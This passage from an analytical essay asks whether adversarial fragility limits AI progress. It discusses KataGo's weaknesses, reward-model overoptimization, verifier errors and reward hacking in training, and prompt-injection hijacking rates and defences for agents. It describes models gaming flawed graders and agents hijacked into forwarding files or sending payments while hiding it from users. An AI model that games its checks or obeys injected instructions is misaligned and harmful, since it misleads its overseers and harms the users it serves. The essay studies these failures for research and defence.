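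All these numbers are assumptions, but there are good reasons to put the 0.85 that high. Rings rarely decide ordinary games, so training does little to correct KataGo's judgement of them. Developers may also have more urgent things to fix, and an attacker who fails with one method can try another. Weaknesses could persist for any of these reasons without a ceiling. Someone who expected weaknesses to disappear as systems improved would choose a lower number. With 0.3 instead of 0.85, persistence would raise the probability of a ceiling from 20% to 44%. Chess gives some support for a lower number, because the blocked-position trick became much less useful as engines got stronger.

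Counting every new jailbreak or ring attack as separate evidence would also be a mistake. Once a weakness has survived several attempted fixes, people on both sides will expect it to survive the next one, so another successful attack gives them even less information than the first did.

The record contains something more informative than persistence, which is that performance kept rising. On the same assumptions, the probability of two years without a plateau is 0.4 if there is a ceiling and 0.95 if there isn't. If someone sees the weakness persist and performance rise, and treats the two as independent once they have assumed a ceiling or no ceiling, the probability becomes

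$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.85 \times 0.95} \approx 11\%$$

So the whole record roughly halves the probability of a nearby ceiling, even though persistence alone raises it slightly.

A flat score also counts for little unless the test has room for improvement. On a test like ImageNet in its later years, two flat years might have a probability of 0.5 even without a capability ceiling. A plateau would then raise the 20% estimate only to about 23%, almost the same as the persistence of the weaknesses does.

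### A ceiling above anything yet reached

Someone who accepts this record can still argue that the ceiling is higher up. Premise 4 is that progress must stop eventually, so past progress can't refute it. KataGo might need to evaluate rings correctly to gain its next 500 points, and language models might reach an obstacle that today's tests don't measure.

This reply protects the claim by making it predict very little. Suppose the ceiling could be so far away that the probability of two flat years is 0.06 with a ceiling and 0.05 without one. Continued progress would then lower the 20% probability of a ceiling only to 19.8%, but a plateau would raise it only to about 23%. Someone who holds this view can't dismiss years of progress as irrelevant and then treat the first flat year as confirmation.

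The claim of a capability ceiling becomes testable once its defenders give a level, a measure and a date. For example, they could predict that no language model will score above 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index before the end of 2028. If the recent rate of about 15 points a year continued, models would pass 180 in the second half of 2027 and the prediction would fail. For Go, the forecast should relate ratings to the logarithm of the amount of training, because ratings can flatten over time even if there is no ceiling.

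The defenders also need to say which changes count as a new method of building systems. KataGo has moved to transformers, Stockfish has added a neural network, and recent language models train to reason at length before they answer. If every such change counts, each old method might have had a ceiling that developers avoided by switching in time. To support this, the defenders would have to show that progress had stopped before each change. But Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was still producing large gains shortly before the developers added a network.

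Even if capability leveled off when predicted, that wouldn't show that fragility was the cause, since a shortage of chips or training data could have the same effect. For a more direct test, KataGo's developers could supply the missing concept by writing a module that judges rings correctly, as they did for ladders, and then train two otherwise identical copies, one with the module and one without. If premise 4 is right, the copy without the module should eventually level off in ordinary play while the other keeps improving.

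In Go the difference would probably be too small to detect, since perfect judgement of rings would gain KataGo at most about 0.7 Elo points at the rate they come up now. The experiment would be more informative in a field where the missing concept affects a large share of ordinary cases. For example, if a driving program misjudged some common kind of junction, its developers could see within a realistic number of trips whether fixing the error let it improve further.

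## How fragility can limit training and use

Capability has kept rising despite persistent weaknesses, but fragility could still limit AI in ways that don't depend on a missing concept. Developers often train one AI system on scores from another, and if the second system is easy to fool, higher scores may not mean real improvement. And however capable a system becomes, people can't safely give it work in which an attacker could exploit its weaknesses to harm them.

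### Training against a learned grader

Developers cannot pay people to judge every answer a language model produces during training, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave and McLean, 2023) argues that training a model against a grader makes the model an adversary of that grader. The program that attacked KataGo learned whatever moves made KataGo lose. In the same way, a model trained against a grader learns to write whatever text scores highly, whether the text is good or the grader is wrong about it. This can happen without the model intending to cheat, because the training procedure itself searches for higher scores. The paper adds that very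 simple algorithms can find inputs that fool much more complicated networks, and that reward models still give high scores to some gibberish.

They consider training against a learned grader one of the riskiest methods. Imitation learning, in which a model copies human examples, is safer because the model isn't rewarded for finding a grader's mistakes, but it reaches only about human level. Tools that inspect a finished model are also less vulnerable, though the risk returns if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

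People can correct the grader during training. This helps, but the model may find new mistakes in the grader faster than people can fix them, or it may learn to fool the people too. Gleave and McLean mention a system that learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

Their argument is about safety, and they don't conclude that capabilities will stall. They estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy), a 45% chance of a solution afterwards and a 35% chance of none. So they thought it 80% likely that transformative AI would arrive while systems were still exploitable. To derive a performance ceiling from their argument, someone would have to show that a model's further gains in score eventually come only from the grader's mistakes.

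### When higher scores mean worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and selected answers that the smaller models scored highly.

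In the simplest method, best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to a question and the grader picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

*R* is the true reward, on a scale where the starting model averages 0 and one unit is a standard deviation. The distance *d* is how far selection has moved the answers from what the starting model would write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The coefficient *α* is how fast the true reward rises at first, and *β* is how quickly the grader's mistakes reduce that gain.

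The true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the peak is at 5 and the return to zero at 10. A less robust grader has a higher *β*, so its peak comes sooner. These values are only illustrations:

| *d* | Answers per question (*n*) | True reward if *β* = 0.1 | True reward if *β* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | About 147 | 1.6 | 1 |
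| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | About 196 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | About 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −15 |

Past the peak, the grader picks answers that it scores higher but that are worse. With *β* = 0.1, best-of-*n* would not reach the peak in practice, because that would take almost 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then went up to 60,000, or a *d* of about 3.2.

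Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with *β* log *d* in place of *βd*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

Random errors in the grader can't easily explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the grader's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for higher scores would then raise the average true reward by only half as much as the average score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the grader's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the grader may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.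 This resembles KataGo's mistake with rings.

Larger graders had a lower *β*, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a steady gain in robustness. A larger main model didn't exploit the grader any faster. The 6-billion-parameter model reached its peak at almost the same distance as the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The researchers warn that this may change once models are capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately.

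Another way to improve a grader is to train it on more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help. In their model of the problem, with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once *K* is well above log *M*, further optimisation adds nothing, and more comparisons improve the result very slowly. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, though for the smallest grader log *M* itself fitted almost as well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root by about 40%, and doubling the number from there raises it by less than 3%.

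This is the strongest argument for a performance ceiling caused by fragility, although the curve never completely levels off. But the formula describes the gain over a particular starting model, so developers can also make progress by starting from a better one. It also assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance, but developers can collect new ones on the model's latest answers and retrain the grader. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* such rounds would add *βd* log *k* to the final true reward, under simplifying assumptions that they didn't test.

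### Rewards that a program can check

In some fields, developers can replace the learned grader with a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing it to a known solution or running the model's code against tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has improved models' reasoning in mathematics and programming.

Training a model with rewards based on a check is only as reliable as the check. Formal proofs are close to ideal, because a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. But a model can still earn a reward it doesn't deserve if the formal statement differs from what people meant to prove. Tests of code leave bigger gaps, since a program can pass them all and still fail on an input they don't cover.

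Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that a weak check can badly mislead training. They trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but their checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check without solving the task. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

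This was designed to be close to a worst case, with an easy shortcut that the model had already seen in earlier training. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose along with the reward when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded part of training.

The rate of accepted answers can rise despite such a decline. Suppose the share of a model's answers that the checker accepts rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%. The model's rate of correct answers then falls from 42% (0.6 × 0.7) to 40% (0.8 × 0.5), even though its reward rises by a third.

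Moya and colleagues also prove that developers can't detect the problem from the training record alone. The checker gives an accepted answer the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so training would leave the same record if every accepted answer were correct. Someone has to judge at least some accepted answers by another method. When the researchers did this for a quarter of them and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. Checking all of them raised this to 97.2%.

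Those audits were always right and took almost no resources, which is unlikely in fields where only an expert can judge an answer. Some developers add a learned judge to catch what the program misses, but this brings back a learned grader, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that it takes extra memory and computation during training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, cites evidence that a weak checker can show gains that an independent panel doesn't confirm, and that the gap between the checker's results and the panel's widens as training continues.

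Developers may at least be able to find a bad checker before they train on it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly, then weakened the checker in seven realistic ways. An audit of the checker and a short pilot let them predict what kind of failure each training run would produce.

Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, also varies a lot between finished models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents (models that take actions, such as running code or sending email) cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In late 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon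 cheated in 8.0% of runs. These rates don't show how much capability any of the models lost to flawed rewards in training, but they suggest that current methods don't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

A reliable reward removes one obstacle to higher average-case performance, but even an exact one does not make the trained system robust. The rules of Go determine who has won, so KataGo had no learned grader to exploit, yet it still misjudged rings of stones.

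Fragile graders can waste training and even reverse its benefits. But this limit on training is specific to the grader and training method, and developers can raise it with better graders, better starting models, exact checks or human audits. A lasting ceiling is most plausible for work that is hard to check by any means, such as long-term planning, where even experts may not know for years whether a plan was good.

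### Agents that read hostile text

An email assistant has to read messages from strangers. If one of them contains hidden instructions, the assistant may follow those instead of its user's, and forward private files or send a payment. This attack is called prompt injection, though NIST, the US standards agency, calls it agent hijacking. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker.

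The University of Edinburgh quotes Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist then at Google DeepMind, as saying that people won't be able to deploy models as widely as they would like if it is trivial to make the models do bad things. This is a limit on use, and how strict it is depends on how much hostile text the agent reads, how much damage it could do and how often an attacker can try again.

Developers publish some of the relevant rates in system cards, which report the results of a model's safety tests. The first rows below cover two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, respectively. The figures for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Gemini and Nemotron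 come from iAfrica.

| Model and test | Hijacked in one attempt | Hijacked within several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |
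| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | – | 94.3% within 15 |

The rows for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 come from different tests, so they don't measure progress between those models. The rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same test and show a real improvement. The difference between the settings for Opus 4.6 is just as important, because the same model went from never failing to failing most of the time when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker could keep trying.

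Attempts to hijack Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. Apparently, almost every attack fails in some situations, while a few tries are enough in others.

Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose one task in a hundred exposes an agent to hostile text, and the agent is as robust as Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. The expected loss per task is then

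| Loss from one hijacking | Attacker has one attempt | Attacker has 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.20 | $2 |
| $1 million | $20 | $200 |

A company might accept a cost of 20 cents on a task that saves it several dollars, but probably not $200. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, and it would probably rise as agents gained control of more money and attracted more attackers.

Safeguards can greatly reduce hijacking rates. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8 gives a hijacking rate of 31.5% per attempt in a web browser without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July, Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones agents meet, a perfect score would be compatible with attacks succeeding in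 about 2% of scenarios. Attackers who adapt can also go beyond the scenarios tested. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Good results can also mean that a test has become too easy. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, leaving their scores almost no room to rise. In the Gray Swan figures from the same month, however, attackers hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol 20% of the time within 15 attempts.

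Resistance to prompt injection doesn't alone determine whether a model goes on sale. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of successful prompt injection without safeguards in the May table, at 5.9%, but VentureBeat noted that nobody could buy it yet. Its absence from the market is therefore poor evidence that prompt injection keeps capable models from being released. A developer may have other reasons to withhold a model, including the harm a malicious user could do by jailbreaking it.

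### What protection costs

A fragile system can still do valuable work if people limit what it can reach, monitor what it does and approve its most important actions. Limits on access worked extremely well for Opus 4.6 in the restricted coding environment. But an agent that can't open web pages or read email can't do jobs that require them.

Filters have a similar drawback. When a filter called PromptGuard flags a document as suspicious, it discards the whole document, including any information the agent needed. In one test under attack, the filter stopped most of the attacks, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026).

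The same article describes a defence that didn't have this drawback. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained small agents to check before each action whether it served the user's request. When not under attack, one of the trained agents finished 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before this training. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept adapting for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of 40 especially difficult cases.

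The researchers also found that training on more attacks can give less protection. They retrained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. The first copy failed in 19 of 40 cases against the most effective of three unfamiliar attacks, and the second failed in 11. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few techniques in different words. The sample is small, but the result fits the nine-round experiment in Go.

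Some defences can work even when the model fails to recognise an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control. This method tracks which data came from untrusted sources and stops that data from triggering sensitive actions. It can give a firm guarantee, but it interferes with tasks in which outside data should affect an action. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to get the amount and account number from documents that other people send.

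Human approval takes time. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each action and the agent takes 200 actions a day, checking them all takes 100 minutes. Checking only the five riskiest takes two and a half minutes but leaves the other 195 unchecked. Based on the table of expected losses above, a $2 check per task would be well worth it for an agent that could lose $1 million, but wasteful for one that could lose $10,000 and faced a single attempt.

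People can also miss an attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which attackers had to hijack agents and hide the hijacking from the user. In total, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all. A person who sees only the agent's final answer may therefore approve work that an attacker has altered.

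These costs could slow AI development if customers bought so little that developers couldn't afford to train better models. They also give developers a reason to invest in robustness. Gleave and McLean expect that once much of the economy depends on vulnerable AI, this work could attract as much money as all of information security does today. They compare it to cryptography, where codebreakers spent decades breaking new ciphers. A cipher introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, is still considered secure in practice. Nobody has yet found a comparable defence for AI systems that have to accept input from strangers.
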